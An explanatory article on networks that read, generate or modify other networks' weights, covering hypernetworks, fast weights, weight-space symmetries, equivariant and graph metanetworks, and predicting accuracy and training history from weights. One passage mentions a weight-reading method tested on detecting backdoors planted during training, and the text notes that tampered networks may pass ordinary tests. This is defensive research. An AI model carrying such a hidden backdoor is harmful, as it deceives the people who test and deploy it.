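# Neural networks that read, generate or modify other networks' weights

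## Weights, training and four ways one network can act on another

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function can do something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. In almost all machine learning, a fixed rule written by people makes these changes. Since the early 1990s, a smaller line of research has given part of the job to other neural networks. Some take the weights of a trained network as input and predict how it will behave. Others output weights for an untrained network, compute the weight changes at each training step, or turn a small trained network into the starting point for a larger one. The network whose weights they read or set is called the target network.

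### What a weight is, and what one training step does

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers x by a table of weights W, adds a list of biases b and passes every result through a simple fixed function σ, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output, σ(Wx + b), is the input to the next layer. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 numbers needs a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. "Weight" here means any trainable number, including biases, as in *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2018). All the weights of a network form one long list, so each possible setting is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, called weight space.

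Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number that says how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × (gradient entry for w)

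where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

A network with one input and two layers of one weight each is enough to show how gradient descent works. It computes y = w₂ · σ(w₁ · x), where σ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and the only training example has input 1 and correct output 3. The network outputs 2, so the squared error loss is (2 − 3)² = 1. The gradient entry for w₁ is 2(y − 3) · w₂ · x = −4, and the entry for w₂ is 2(y − 3) · w₁ · x = −2. Both are negative, so both weights should increase. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, they become 1.2 and 2.1, the output becomes 2.52, and the loss falls to about 0.23. Real training repeats this step on many batches of examples, usually with a refined update rule such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients.

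Even in this toy example, a weight means very little on its own, for two reasons. The entry for w₁ contains w₂, so the right change to one weight depends on the value of the other. The settings (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0.5, 4) also compute exactly the same function, an example of the symmetries of weight space.

### Saved copies, collections and small changes

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at some point in training. A model zoo is a collection of trained networks assembled as data. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the main zoos in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, and those of small networks are much larger than the one for transformers, the design behind today's language models. Eilertsen and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers, each three to five layers deep, and saved checkpoints during training to produce 320,000 samples. Unterthiner and colleagues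 (2020) trained 120,000. The survey's transformer entry is a set of ten vision models, each trained further in 24 ways, for 240 in all. Zoos of large networks stay small because each network needs its own training run.

That further training is fine-tuning: somebody takes a trained network and continues on new data, often to suit it to a narrower job. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, which isolates what the fine-tuning changed. For a large network this difference is as big as the network itself, and a LoRA adapter (for low-rank adaptation) avoids that cost. It freezes the original table W and adds a correction that is the product of two thin tables:

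W + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 table at rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so the adapter has 65,536 trainable weights instead of 16,777,216, or 1/256 as many. The correction can act along only eight directions at once, but this is often enough in practice, and the adapter is small enough for other networks to read or write. According to the survey, Dravid and colleagues (2024) collected 60,000 adapters for an image generator, each tuned to a single photograph of a celebrity.

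### Four operations on weights

The methods differ in what goes in and what comes out.

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The weights of a trained network, or a weight difference | A fact about that network, such as its accuracy, its training settings or a description of its behaviour |
| Generating | A description of a task or an architecture, an example input, or random noise | Weights, or an adapter, for a target network |
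| Updating | The target's gradients at one training step, usually with a record of earlier steps | A change to each weight, applied before the next step |
| Enlarging | The weights of a small trained network | Starting weights for a larger network, which then trains further |

Reading is ordinary supervised learning with networks' weights as the inputs. A zoo of, say, 30,000 networks provides training examples that pair each network's weights with a known fact about it, such as its test accuracy, and the reader network learns to predict the fact from the weights.

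One network can generate another's weights in two ways. In the first, a network g with its own weights φ, called a hypernetwork, takes a description z and outputs the target's weights, θ = g(z). It trains without correct weights to copy. The target runs on real data with the weights it received, the error is backpropagated through the target into g, and training adjusts only φ. *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) contrasts this with a standard network, which learns θ directly from data. In the second way, a generative model like those that make images trains on a collection of already trained weights, then samples new ones that resemble them.

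Generating weights on demand is most clearly useful when one job needs many slightly different networks. In *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2026) work on classifiers that must cope with missing measurements, as when a doctor has ordered some tests and not others. Ideally, each combination of available measurements would have its own classifier. With 20 measurements, that makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, classifiers, too many to train one by one. Instead, a single hypernetwork takes the list of available measurements as z and generates the matching classifier's weights. Fumanal-Idocin et al. point out that a hypernetwork cannot give very different weights for nearly identical descriptions, so it compromises wherever the best weights change abruptly.

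A learned optimizer is a small network that updates another network, replacing the hand-written rule that turns a gradient into a step. Enlarging a network requires a growth operator, which can be a fixed formula or a trained network. The survey by Han and colleagues divides the field into understanding, representing and generating weights, with no separate branch for updating or enlarging. Research on optimizers and growth comes mostly from people who wanted cheaper training and weren't particularly interested in weights themselves.

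### From fast weights to weights as data

In a conventional network the weights stop changing when training ends. This includes recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep their short-term memory in a list of numbers (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*). In *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed keeping the memory in the weights themselves. His design uses two networks. Gradient descent sets the weights of the first, which then stay fixed. At every item in the sequence, the first network changes the weights of the second, so the second computes a different function as the context changes. He tested the design in two small experiments.

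One version of the method survives in the attention mechanism of transformers, which are now widely used. At each step the first network outputs two lists, a key k and a value v, and adds their product, the table vkᵀ, to the second network's weights. When a later query q arrives, multiplying the table by q returns the sum of all stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Attention computes the same sum, except that it first applies softmax, a normalising function, to the match scores. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), co-written by Schmidhuber, takes its title from this similarity. It also claims that before 1991 no network had learned by gradient descent to quickly compute such changes for another network or for itself. The claim has to be this narrow because a footnote in Schmidhuber's next paper on the subject credits Möller and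 Thrun (1990), along with his own work, for networks that learn to make lasting weight changes in a second network.

In the next paper, *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), Schmidhuber gave every connection in a network an address. He added output units that could select an address and change the weight there, and an input unit that received the weight's current value. The network could in principle read and change all of its own weights, including those that controlled the changes. He offered the design as a thought experiment and did not test it. The training procedure must store on the order of n² numbers for a network with n connections, so a modest network of a million weights would need about a trillion.

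Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, made the idea practical. They also drew on work that used simulated evolution to find a small network that would generate the weights of a large one, but they replaced evolution with gradient descent. Their hypernetwork receives a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each block of the target's weights, and training adjusts the embeddings too. On handwritten digits, a 4-number embedding and a hypernetwork of 4,240 parameters produced a block of 12,544 weights, and the target classified 99.24% of the test images correctly, against 99.28% with ordinary training. The method lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. An image classifier with 2.236 million weights had an error rate of 5.66%, while a version whose weights were generated from 0.148 million learned numbers had an error rate of 7.23%. Ha and colleagues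 attribute the difference to the shared generator, which imposes a common pattern on layers that need different filters.

Their second design came closer to Schmidhuber's. A small recurrent network rescaled the weights of a larger one, an LSTM, at every character of a text. On a standard test of predicting the next character, this design scored 1.265 bits per character (lower is better), against 1.312 for the plain LSTM. But an LSTM with layer normalisation, a short fixed formula that rescales the signals inside the network, did about as well, at 1.267. Combining the two methods did better than either, at 1.250.

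Earlier work aimed to produce weights. Around 2020, researchers with large collections of trained networks, called model zoos, began to study the weights themselves, and trained networks to predict accuracy and training settings from weights alone. Han and colleagues argue that trained weights are now "a new data modality", alongside images and text. *Weight Space Learning*, an invited talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, rests on the hypothesis that trained networks occupy only a thin, structured part of weight space, and lays out a route to one large general-purpose model trained on other networks. If the hypothesis holds, such a model could learn that structure, but most of the support so far comes from small networks.

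### One question and three tests

Nobody can say what each weight in a large network means, but ordinary training already shows, in a limited way, that a machine can improve the weights anyway. The loss in the two-weight example fell from 1 to 0.23 without any account of what either weight stood for. But training has to compute the gradient afresh from data at every step, and nothing learned from training one network carries over to the next. A network trained on other networks would have to learn regularities that carry over, though nobody would need to be able to state them. If this works on large systems, it is evidence against the complexity brake, the claim that a system becomes harder to improve as it grows more complex because improving it requires understanding it. Success only on toy systems would not be evidence against that claim.

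One of three tests that apply to every method is transfer, meaning whether the method works on networks it was not trained on. These range from networks with the same architecture but a different random initialization to networks with an architecture of another type and size. Han and colleagues find that the simplest readers, which ignore symmetries, often fail to transfer between architectures.

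A fair comparison with ordinary training gives both sides the same computing budget, uses a well-tuned standard optimizer, and counts the computation needed to build the method, including the model zoo. Generated weights that beat random ones may still save only a few minutes of ordinary training. For a method that reads weights to predict accuracy, the baseline takes even less computation, because anyone with test data can run the network and measure its accuracy directly.

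Han and colleagues write that researchers have validated current methods mostly on small and medium networks, and that attempts on transformers and image generators typically cover only part of the weights or use undertrained checkpoints.

The 2016 hypernetworks show that a method can pass one test and not another. Each hypernetwork was trained together with a single target network, so a new target required training a new hypernetwork, and transfer was not tested. They did worse than ordinary training on images and better on text, though only slightly better once the baseline had layer normalisation. The largest character model had 26.5 million weights, while a frontier-scale network has about a trillion, nearly 40,000 times as many.

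## Symmetries of weights and networks built to respect them

Many different lists of weights compute exactly the same function, and none of them is the standard version. A network that takes weights as input has to handle this property, which images and text mostly lack. Most of the difficulty comes from hidden neurons, the ones between a network's input and its output, because they have no natural order.

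### One function, many weight files

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The hidden neurons use ReLU, the function σ that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Hidden neuron | Weights from the two inputs | Bias | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3, −1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |

For the input (1, 1), neurons A, B and C produce 3, 1 and 2, so the network outputs 2·3 + 1·1 − 1·2 = 5. Its weight file lists the incoming weights, then the biases, then the outgoing weights:

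1, 2, 3, −1, 0, 1 | 0, −1, 1 | 2, 1, −1

If the file lists the neurons in the order C, A, B instead, it becomes:

0, 1, 1, 2, 3, −1 | 1, 0, −1 | −1, 2, 1

All twelve numbers are different, but the output is still −1·2 + 2·3 + 1·1 = 5. The two files give the same output for every other input as well, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The outgoing weights have to move together with the incoming ones. If only the incoming weights and biases move, the output for (1, 1) becomes 6.

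Hecht-Nielsen described this permutation symmetry in 1990. A layer of three neurons has 3! = 6 orderings, and a layer of 512 has 512!, or about 10^1166. A network with two layers of 512 neurons has about 10^2333, since each layer can be reordered independently.

ReLU layers have a second symmetry. For any positive number c, σ(cz) = cσ(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Neuron A could have incoming weights 10 and 20 and outgoing weight 0.2, and it would still add 6 to the output above. This symmetry is why the two-weight network in the earlier training example computes the same function at several weight settings. Each hidden neuron has its own c, which can take any positive value, so the equivalent settings form a continuum.

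LoRA adapters have an ambiguity of their own. The correction BA stays the same if any invertible r × r table G, where r is the rank, multiplies one factor and its inverse multiplies the other:

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

At rank 1, G is a single number. The factors B = (2, 4) and A = (3, 1) give the same correction as (4, 8) and (1.5, 0.5). At rank 8, G contains 64 numbers, so two adapters with identical effects can have files that look unrelated. Multiplying the factors out removes the ambiguity but produces the full-sized table that LoRA was meant to avoid.

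Permutation matters most for networks from separate training runs. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so models fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually keep its neuron order, and their weight differences line up position by position. Adapters for the same frozen model also line up, except for the choice of G.

### Why flattened weights are hard to learn from

The simplest reader strings all the weights into one list and feeds it to a fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). An MLP has separate trained weights for each input position, so what it learns about neuron A in the first position doesn't carry over to a file where neuron A comes last. NVIDIA's *Designing Deep Networks to Process Other Deep Networks* compares this with images, where convolutional networks do better than MLPs because a small shift of the picture hardly affects them.

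The usual test of a reader uses small networks that each store one picture. Such a network, called an implicit neural representation, takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its brightness or colour. The reader receives only the weights and must identify what the picture shows. Two papers from early 2023, *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues) and *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues), report this test on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each reader classified correctly. Guessing would score 10%. Because the two groups ran separate experiments, scores are comparable only within a column.

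| Reader | Digits, Navon et al. | Clothing, Navon et al. | Digits, Zhou et al. | Clothing, Zhou et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on flattened weights | 17.55 | 19.91 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| MLP trained with permuted copies | 29.26 | 22.76 | 21.0 | 15.9 |
| MLP after alignment | 58.98 | 47.79 | not tested | not tested |
| Equivariant network | 85.71 | 67.06 | 92.9 | 75.6 |

An MLP trained on the digit images themselves is almost always right, so it scores much higher than any of these methods. Anyone who has the small network can recover the image by running it once per pixel. The test is therefore a way to measure how well a network can extract information from weights, rather than a practical way to recognise digits.

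Training on permuted copies means adding versions of each network with its neurons randomly reordered and its label unchanged, in the hope that the reader learns to ignore the order. A target with two hidden layers of 32 neurons has about 7 × 10^70 orderings, so a training set can contain only a tiny fraction of them. Zhou and colleagues found that MLPs with as many parameters as their equivariant networks struggled to fit even the training data, especially with permuted copies.

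Alignment tries to put every network's neurons into a common order before the reader receives the network. The best-known method, Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), searches for the reordering of one network's hidden neurons that best matches them to another's. It was originally designed for merging networks. Averaging the two files of the three-neuron network above, entry by entry, gives a network that outputs 4.25 for the input (1, 1), although both files give 5. Putting the neurons in matching order first makes the average equal to the original network.

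No reordering makes the weights of separately trained networks identical, and whether merging works depends on how similar the weights become. Han and colleagues credit Entezari and colleagues (2022) with showing that, once permutations are accounted for, separately trained networks lie in the same basin, a region of weight space where the loss does not rise along the straight line between them. Git Re-Basin provided practical algorithms for finding the permutations. Later work on generating weights, such as re-basined flow matching, also aligns its training networks first.

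In the experiments of Navon and colleagues, alignment scored twice as high as permuted copies but still far below the equivariant network. They add that finding a good alignment is hard and gets harder as the networks and the collection grow, and that their own method gains more from extra training data. *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (2023) describes a neural network that takes the weights of two networks and outputs the permutations that align them. It uses the layers of Navon and colleagues, so it still depends on the equivariant approach that alignment is meant to be an alternative to.

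### Deriving a layer that commutes with reordering

A reader that predicts one property of a network should be invariant, meaning that reordering the target's neurons doesn't change the prediction. A reader that outputs a new value for every weight should be equivariant, meaning that reordering the target's neurons reorders the output in the same way. The usual design stacks equivariant layers, applies a fixed function to each entry between them, and adds an invariant step at the end if the task needs a single answer.

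The simplest case is a linear layer that takes the d biases b of one hidden layer and outputs d new numbers. In general such a layer is a table L with d² free entries. Equivariance requires LP = PL for every permutation matrix P, a table with a single 1 in each row and column that reorders a list. Written out for the entries, this says that L(i, j) must equal L(π(i), π(j)) for every reordering π. Some reordering takes any diagonal position to any other, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. Some reordering also takes any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so all the off-diagonal entries must be equal too. Two free numbers remain:

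L(b) = αb + β · sum(b) · 1

The DeepSets layer, which Zaheer and colleagues (2017) introduced for data without an order, multiplies each number in a list by α and adds β times the list's sum. Reordering the input therefore reorders the output in the same way. With α = 2 and β = −1, the list (1, 2, 4) has sum 7 and becomes (−5, −3, 1), while the reordered list (4, 1, 2) becomes (1, −5, −3). For a layer of 512 neurons, requiring this property reduces the free parameters of a linear map from 262,144 to two.

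Weight tables need more care because their rows and columns both change order. Let W_m be the table that connects hidden layer m − 1 to hidden layer m, in a target with M tables. Reordering each hidden layer with its own permutation matrix P_m changes the weights as follows:

W_1 → P_1ᵀ W_1

W_m → P_mᵀ W_m P_(m−1), for the tables in between

W_M → W_M P_(M−1)

b_m → P_mᵀ b_m, for each hidden layer

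The same permutation P_m acts on the rows of W_m and the columns of W_(m+1). The two cancel inside the network, so its function stays the same. The first weight matrix has no permutation on its right and the last has none on its left, because inputs and outputs have fixed meanings and cannot be reordered.

For a single table whose rows and columns reorder independently, the argument about positions leaves a linear layer with four free numbers. Two entries can be the same entry, share only a row, share only a column, or share neither, and each of these relations gets one number. The new value of an entry is a weighted sum of its old value, its row sum, its column sum and the sum of the whole table. An unrestricted linear layer on a 512 by 512 table would need about 69 billion weights.

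Since neighbouring tables share a permutation, the full layer can also pass information between them. Let k be the neuron that sends along a weight W(j, k) and j the neuron that receives. In the version of Zhou and colleagues, leaving biases aside, the new value of W(j, k) is a weighted sum of:

- its old value,
- the sum of all weights entering j and the sum of all weights leaving j,
- the sum of all weights entering k and the sum of all weights leaving k,
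- the total of every weight table in the network.

The equivariant layer has separate free parameters for each weight matrix, but their number does not depend on how wide the target network's layers are. A target with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and one output has three weight matrices containing 1,120 weights in total. An unrestricted linear layer acting on those weights has 1,254,400 free parameters, while the equivariant one has 22. In practice, each layer keeps several numbers per weight, so each free parameter becomes a small matrix. Zhou and colleagues prove that their formula covers every linear layer with the required symmetry.

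The formula assumes that input neurons can be reordered among themselves, and output neurons likewise, just as hidden neurons can. Removing that assumption gives a layer equivalent to the one Navon and colleagues derived, but its size then grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs, which Zhou and colleagues consider prohibitive for classifiers with tens of thousands of classes. They instead keep the small layer and add position codes to the input and output neurons, so that the network reading the weights can still tell them apart. In their image tests, this did at least as well as the larger layer, and on CIFAR-10 it needed 35% as many parameters.

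### What the equivariant layers achieved

Equivariant networks do much better than MLPs in the picture tests, but the task remains hard. On CIFAR-10 colour photographs, Zhou and colleagues' best reader scored 46.6%, against 18.9% for an MLP trained on permuted copies. Networks that store the same picture also differ in more than the order of their neurons. Navon and colleagues' reader already ignored that order, yet its score rose from 67.06% to 75.12% when they trained ten networks per clothing picture, each from a different random initialization.

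They also tested whether a network can repair another network in one pass. The targets were classifiers that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes. Their accuracy fell to 60.92% on pictures with added rotation, noise and colour changes, where guessing scores 50%. The reader took a classifier's weights v and output a correction Δv, and the classifier then ran with v − Δv. On classifiers and pictures held out of training, this raised accuracy to 71.36%, compared with 67.66% for an MLP with alignment and 64.33% for an MLP alone. The baselines do not include fine-tuning on a few corrupted pictures, which would be the relevant comparison for a user.

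Zhou and colleagues used a network to edit pictures by changing the weights of the small networks that stored them. For thickening handwritten digits, the error, measured against digits thickened with ordinary image software, was 0.068 with their layer and 0.306 with an MLP. The gap was smaller for raising the contrast of colour photographs, at 0.020 against 0.031. A version of their layer that processed each weight in isolation had an error of 0.197 on the digits, so thickening needs information about how weights relate to each other.

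Modelling the symmetry did not help in another of their experiments, where the task was to look at an untrained network and choose which 5% of its weights to keep so that the thinned network would still train well. On CIFAR-10, networks thinned by the equivariant layer reached 41.4% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for the version that treated each weight alone and 21.1% for a random choice. The standard method, which first trains the full network and then removes the smallest weights, reached 44.0%. The gain from modelling the symmetry is also modest when predicting a classifier's accuracy, since simple statistics of each layer's weights already ignore their order.

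Navon and colleagues note that each of their layers works for only one target architecture, and that their networks were difficult to train on some tasks. Zhou and colleagues extended their layers to simple convolutional networks, but not to transformers or residual networks, whose skip connections carry signals past some layers. They acknowledge this limit and add that the layers' memory use is an obstacle to handling very large target networks.

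### Turning the target into a graph

Kofinas and colleagues (2024) and Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, proposed a more flexible approach that treats the target network as a graph. Neurons become nodes, weights become values on the edges, and an existing type of network, the graph neural network, processes the result.

Every node i holds a list of numbers v_i, and every edge from node j to node i holds a list e_ij, which starts out as the weight, possibly with added information such as the layer number. Lim and colleagues also allow one list u for the whole graph. Each round of processing makes three updates:

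v_i ← f(v_i, sum over neighbours j of g(v_i, v_j, e_ij, u), u)

e_ij ← h(v_i, v_j, e_ij, u)

u ← q(sum of all node lists, sum of all edge lists, u)

The functions f, g, h and q are small trained networks. In each round, every neuron combines summaries of its edges, and every edge is then updated with the results from its two end neurons. Over several rounds, each edge gains information about more of the network. The final edge lists give one prediction per weight, or the reader combines them into one prediction for the whole network.

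Equivariance follows automatically because a sum over neighbours does not depend on their order. The same four functions apply to every node and edge, whatever the number of layers or neurons, so one trained reader can process target networks of different shapes. The layers of Navon and colleagues cannot do this because they use separate learned parameters for each pair of tables.

The graph must have the right symmetries, which takes some care with each type of layer. A convolution reuses a small filter at every position of the picture, so a graph of the whole computation would repeat each weight many times. For example, the 4 weights of a 2 by 2 filter are used to compute about 1,024 values on a 32 by 32 picture. Lim and colleagues therefore draw a parameter graph with one edge per weight, where nodes represent channels and parallel edges represent positions in the filter. They treat attention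 layers similarly. A skip connection has no weights, but it adds the output of one layer to that of a later one, so the two can only be reordered together. The parameter graph represents it as an edge with a fixed value of 1.

Using the computation graph removes the need to work out symmetries by hand. Lim and colleagues prove that reordering a target network's neurons leaves its function unchanged if the reordering maps the graph onto itself and preserves neuron types and weight sharing. They also prove that graph metanetworks are equivariant to all such reorderings. To test the method on architectures that earlier equivariant readers could not process, they built collections of convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, among others.

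A stricter test of transfer uses architectures that are missing from the training set. In *Weight Space Representation Learning on Diverse NeRF Architectures*, Ballerini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) trained a graph metanetwork on neural radiance fields, networks that each store one 3D object or scene. They trained it on several architectures and tested it across 13, from three families. The metanetwork could classify and retrieve objects stored in architectures it had not seen in training, and it matched or beat metanetworks specialised for a single architecture. A contrastive training objective, which rewards similar outputs for matching inputs and different outputs for the rest, helped it ignore the architecture. All 13 architectures do the same job, so the result does not show whether a metanetwork trained on 3D objects could interpret, say, a classifier.

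### What equivariant readers can and cannot represent

Forcing a network to respect a symmetry restricts the functions it can compute, which could rule out useful ones. Graph neural networks, for example, always give identical outputs for some pairs of different graphs. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, ICML 2026) settles much of this question for networks that read MLP weights. It proves that the designs of Navon, Zhou, Lim and Kofinas and their colleagues can approximate exactly the same set of functions. A variant by Zhou's group that uses attention has the same expressive power when all the biases within each hidden layer differ.

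The extent of that set depends on the task.

| What the reader must output | Example | Can equivariant readers approximate it? |
|---|---|---|
| A number that depends only on the target's function | Accuracy | Always |
| A number that depends on the weights themselves | The size of the weights, or the curvature of the loss | If the biases within each hidden layer all differ |
| New values that depend on the weights themselves | Which weights to remove | If the biases within each hidden layer all differ |
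| Weights for a new function that depends on the old function | Thickening a stored digit | Only if the architecture is large enough |

The proof for numbers such as accuracy relies on an earlier result by Navon and colleagues that their reader can simulate the target's computation on any input. Two targets that compute different functions must differ on some input, so some reader can distinguish them. A general theorem then implies that readers can approximate any continuous quantity that depends on the function.

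When the quantity depends on the weights themselves, a graph neural network can fail to distinguish two different networks if their neurons have identical biases. Consider two layers of four neurons with equal biases, where each neuron in one layer connects with weight 1 to two neurons in the next. The connections can form one loop through all eight neurons or two separate loops of four. The weight matrix has rank 3 for the single loop and rank 2 for the two loops. But every neuron has the same bias and the same number of connections, so a graph neural network computes the same result for both. Dayan and colleagues use such a pair as their counterexample.

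If all the biases in a layer differ, a reader can sort the neurons by bias. Every reordering of the network then gives the same sorted list, and the reader can compute any continuous function from it. Ordinary training almost never makes two biases equal, but storing weights at very low precision makes ties much more likely. Dayan and colleagues warn that a reader of heavily compressed networks may therefore need a more powerful design. They also extend the results to readers of transformer weights.

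Some edits to a ReLU network's function are impossible at the network's original size, because a ReLU network of fixed size can bend its output only a limited number of times. Equivariant readers return a network of the same shape as the one they receive, so training cannot make them produce these edits. Dayan and colleagues therefore let the reader output eight networks and average their outputs. On the digit-thickening benchmark, this lowered the error of a graph metanetwork from 1.96 to 1.06 (in hundredths), against 1.60 for the best earlier method, without adding parameters to the reader.

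These theorems concern what a reader could represent with the right weights, not whether training finds those weights or how many example networks it needs. Dayan and colleagues leave both questions open. Sorting by bias illustrates the difference, because a tiny change to the biases can swap two neurons whose biases are nearly equal, giving a reader that depends on the sorted order a very different list.

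### How large a network these designs have read

Network size is the more pressing limit. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, write that, with one exception, earlier work applied equivariant readers only to networks of up to tens of thousands of weights. The exception is Knyazev and colleagues (2025), who used a graph metanetwork to forecast how weights would change during training. The largest network it was trained on was a language model with about 1.6 million weights. It also ran on a model with about 111 million weights, but only by sampling 5% of the edges, and each prediction took more than ten seconds.

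A graph metanetwork needs a lot of memory because it keeps a list of numbers for every weight of the target in every round. With 64 numbers per weight at 4 bytes each, one round on a target with 86 million weights takes about 22 gigabytes, and training the metanetwork usually requires storing every round. One round on a target with a trillion weights would take 256 terabytes.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues shrink the graph by following the target network's structure. Their reader spends a few rounds at the level of single neurons, then merges all the neurons of a layer, attention head or block into one node and continues on this much smaller graph. For example, the 262,144 edges between two layers of 512 neurons become a single edge. Merging with a sum or another operation that ignores order preserves the symmetry. For tasks that edit weights, the reader copies the coarse results back to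 the neurons and combines them with the fine detail it saved before merging. Its memory use hardly grows as it gets deeper, while ordinary graph metanetworks run out of memory.

They tested the design on collections of residual networks and vision transformers with up to 86 million weights. The tasks included predicting how well a network generalizes, detecting backdoors (hidden behaviour planted during training) and pruning. They report accuracy equal to or better than that of ordinary graph metanetworks, with the largest gains on the larger transformers and when there were few example networks. Every weight still has to pass through the reader at least once, and a frontier-scale network has roughly 12,000 times as many weights as their largest target.

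Other readers handle large targets by not building in the symmetry. Some, such as that of Schürholt and colleagues (2024), cut weight tables into pieces and feed them to a standard transformer. According to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, such readers typically need more networks to train on and tend to perform worse. Probing avoids the problem by running the target on a set of learned inputs and reading only its responses, which do not depend on the order of the hidden neurons. The number of responses does not grow with the size of the target, but probing requires being able to run it.

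## Predicting a network's accuracy and history from its weights

Some facts about a network are hard to learn by running it. Model files in public repositories often come without training details, and a tampered network may behave normally in every ordinary test. A weight-only reader is designed to recover such facts, including the training data and the probability of tampering, without running the target network.

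### Accuracy from 56 numbers

Predicting test accuracy is the standard task, although accuracy is also the easiest property to measure directly. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) concede in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* that running a network on held-out data would probably be a very strong baseline. They chose the task mainly to find out what trained weights have in common.

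Unterthiner and colleagues' zoo holds about 30,000 networks for each of four image datasets. All share one architecture, with three convolutional layers, a final dense layer and 4,970 weights. The optimizer, learning rate, initialization and other training settings vary at random. The zoo includes networks that trained badly, so many do no better than guessing. The best one on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs reaches only 56% accuracy. For each dataset, they trained predictors on 15,000 networks and tested them on the rest.

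They scored the predictors by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average accuracy. The table gives the results on greyscale CIFAR-10 for one type of predictor, boosted decision trees.

| Input to the predictor | How many numbers | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4,970 | 0.970 |
| Weights of the final layer | 170 | 0.969 |
| Seven statistics of the whole weight list | 7 | 0.914 |
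| The same seven statistics for the weights and the biases of each layer | 56 | 0.984 |
| The training settings, without any weights | 7 | 0.934 |

The seven statistics are the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles. Predictors given these statistics for each layer have about half the error of predictors given all the weights, even though the statistics can be computed from the weights. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that their predictors could not learn to sort numbers, which computing quartiles requires, and that a predictor with 56 inputs needs fewer training examples than one with 4,970.

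The high scores are partly due to the makeup of the zoo. Predictions from the training settings alone score 0.934, and much of the remaining task is to tell failed training runs from successful ones. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, the largest bias in the final layer separates the two groups perfectly. It is below 0.1 in the networks near chance and above 0.1 in all the others. Biases start at zero in this zoo, so a small one probably means that training made little progress. Unterthiner and colleagues also looked for simple rules that would explain the predictions as a whole, and found no clear and consistent signal. Their predictors therefore use regularities that the researchers could not describe, although this was shown only for very small networks.

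### Traces of the training run

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) tried to recover networks' training settings from their weights. Their 16,000 image classifiers each have three to five convolutional layers, followed by three to five fully connected layers, and 20,000 to 390,000 weights in total. They discarded the networks that had failed to learn, which removed the easiest distinction. On networks of a single architecture, a deep reader with about 11 million weights could identify the dataset, optimizer, activation function, initialization and use of data augmentation fairly accurately. Only the batch size was hard to recover.

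A linear classifier that received 480 layer-by-layer statistics performed almost as well. Its coefficients show that the best evidence of the dataset is in the filters of the first convolutional layer, which respond to edges in the training pictures, and that most of the evidence of the optimizer is in the biases of the convolutional layers.

A linear classifier using simple statistics does much worse when those statistics come from only 5,000 consecutive weights at a random place in the network, about 5% of the total. A deep reader given the same weights still recovers much of the training setup. *MLDS* (2021) found a similar gap on a harder version of the dataset question, in which the task was to identify which of 100 artificial data sources a network had learned from. A small neural network was right 46% of the time and a random forest 5%, where chance is 1%. With only five sources, both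 were right at least 99% of the time.

### Learning a summary without labels

A reader trained to predict accuracy learns only what helps it predict accuracy. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, instead trained an autoencoder without labels on a zoo of trained networks. An encoder g compresses a network's weights w into a short vector z, and a decoder h approximately reconstructs w from z. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between w and h(g(w)).

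The encoder is a transformer, so it takes the weights as a sequence of tokens. One version uses one token per weight, and the other uses one token for all the weights of a neuron or filter. Training adds a contrastive loss, which treats two altered copies of the same network as a matching pair. The alterations are reordering neurons, zeroing a random stretch of weights and adding noise. After training, Schürholt and colleagues freeze the encoder and fit a linear predictor from z to each property of interest.

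They compared these choices on a toy zoo of 1,000 networks with 100 weights each, which recognise Tetris shapes in 4-by-4-pixel images. The scores are R² in percent.

| Training loss | Rebuilding the weights | Predicting test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 96.1 | 68.9 |
| Contrastive only | not applicable | 90.8 |
| Both | 84.1 | 90.2 |

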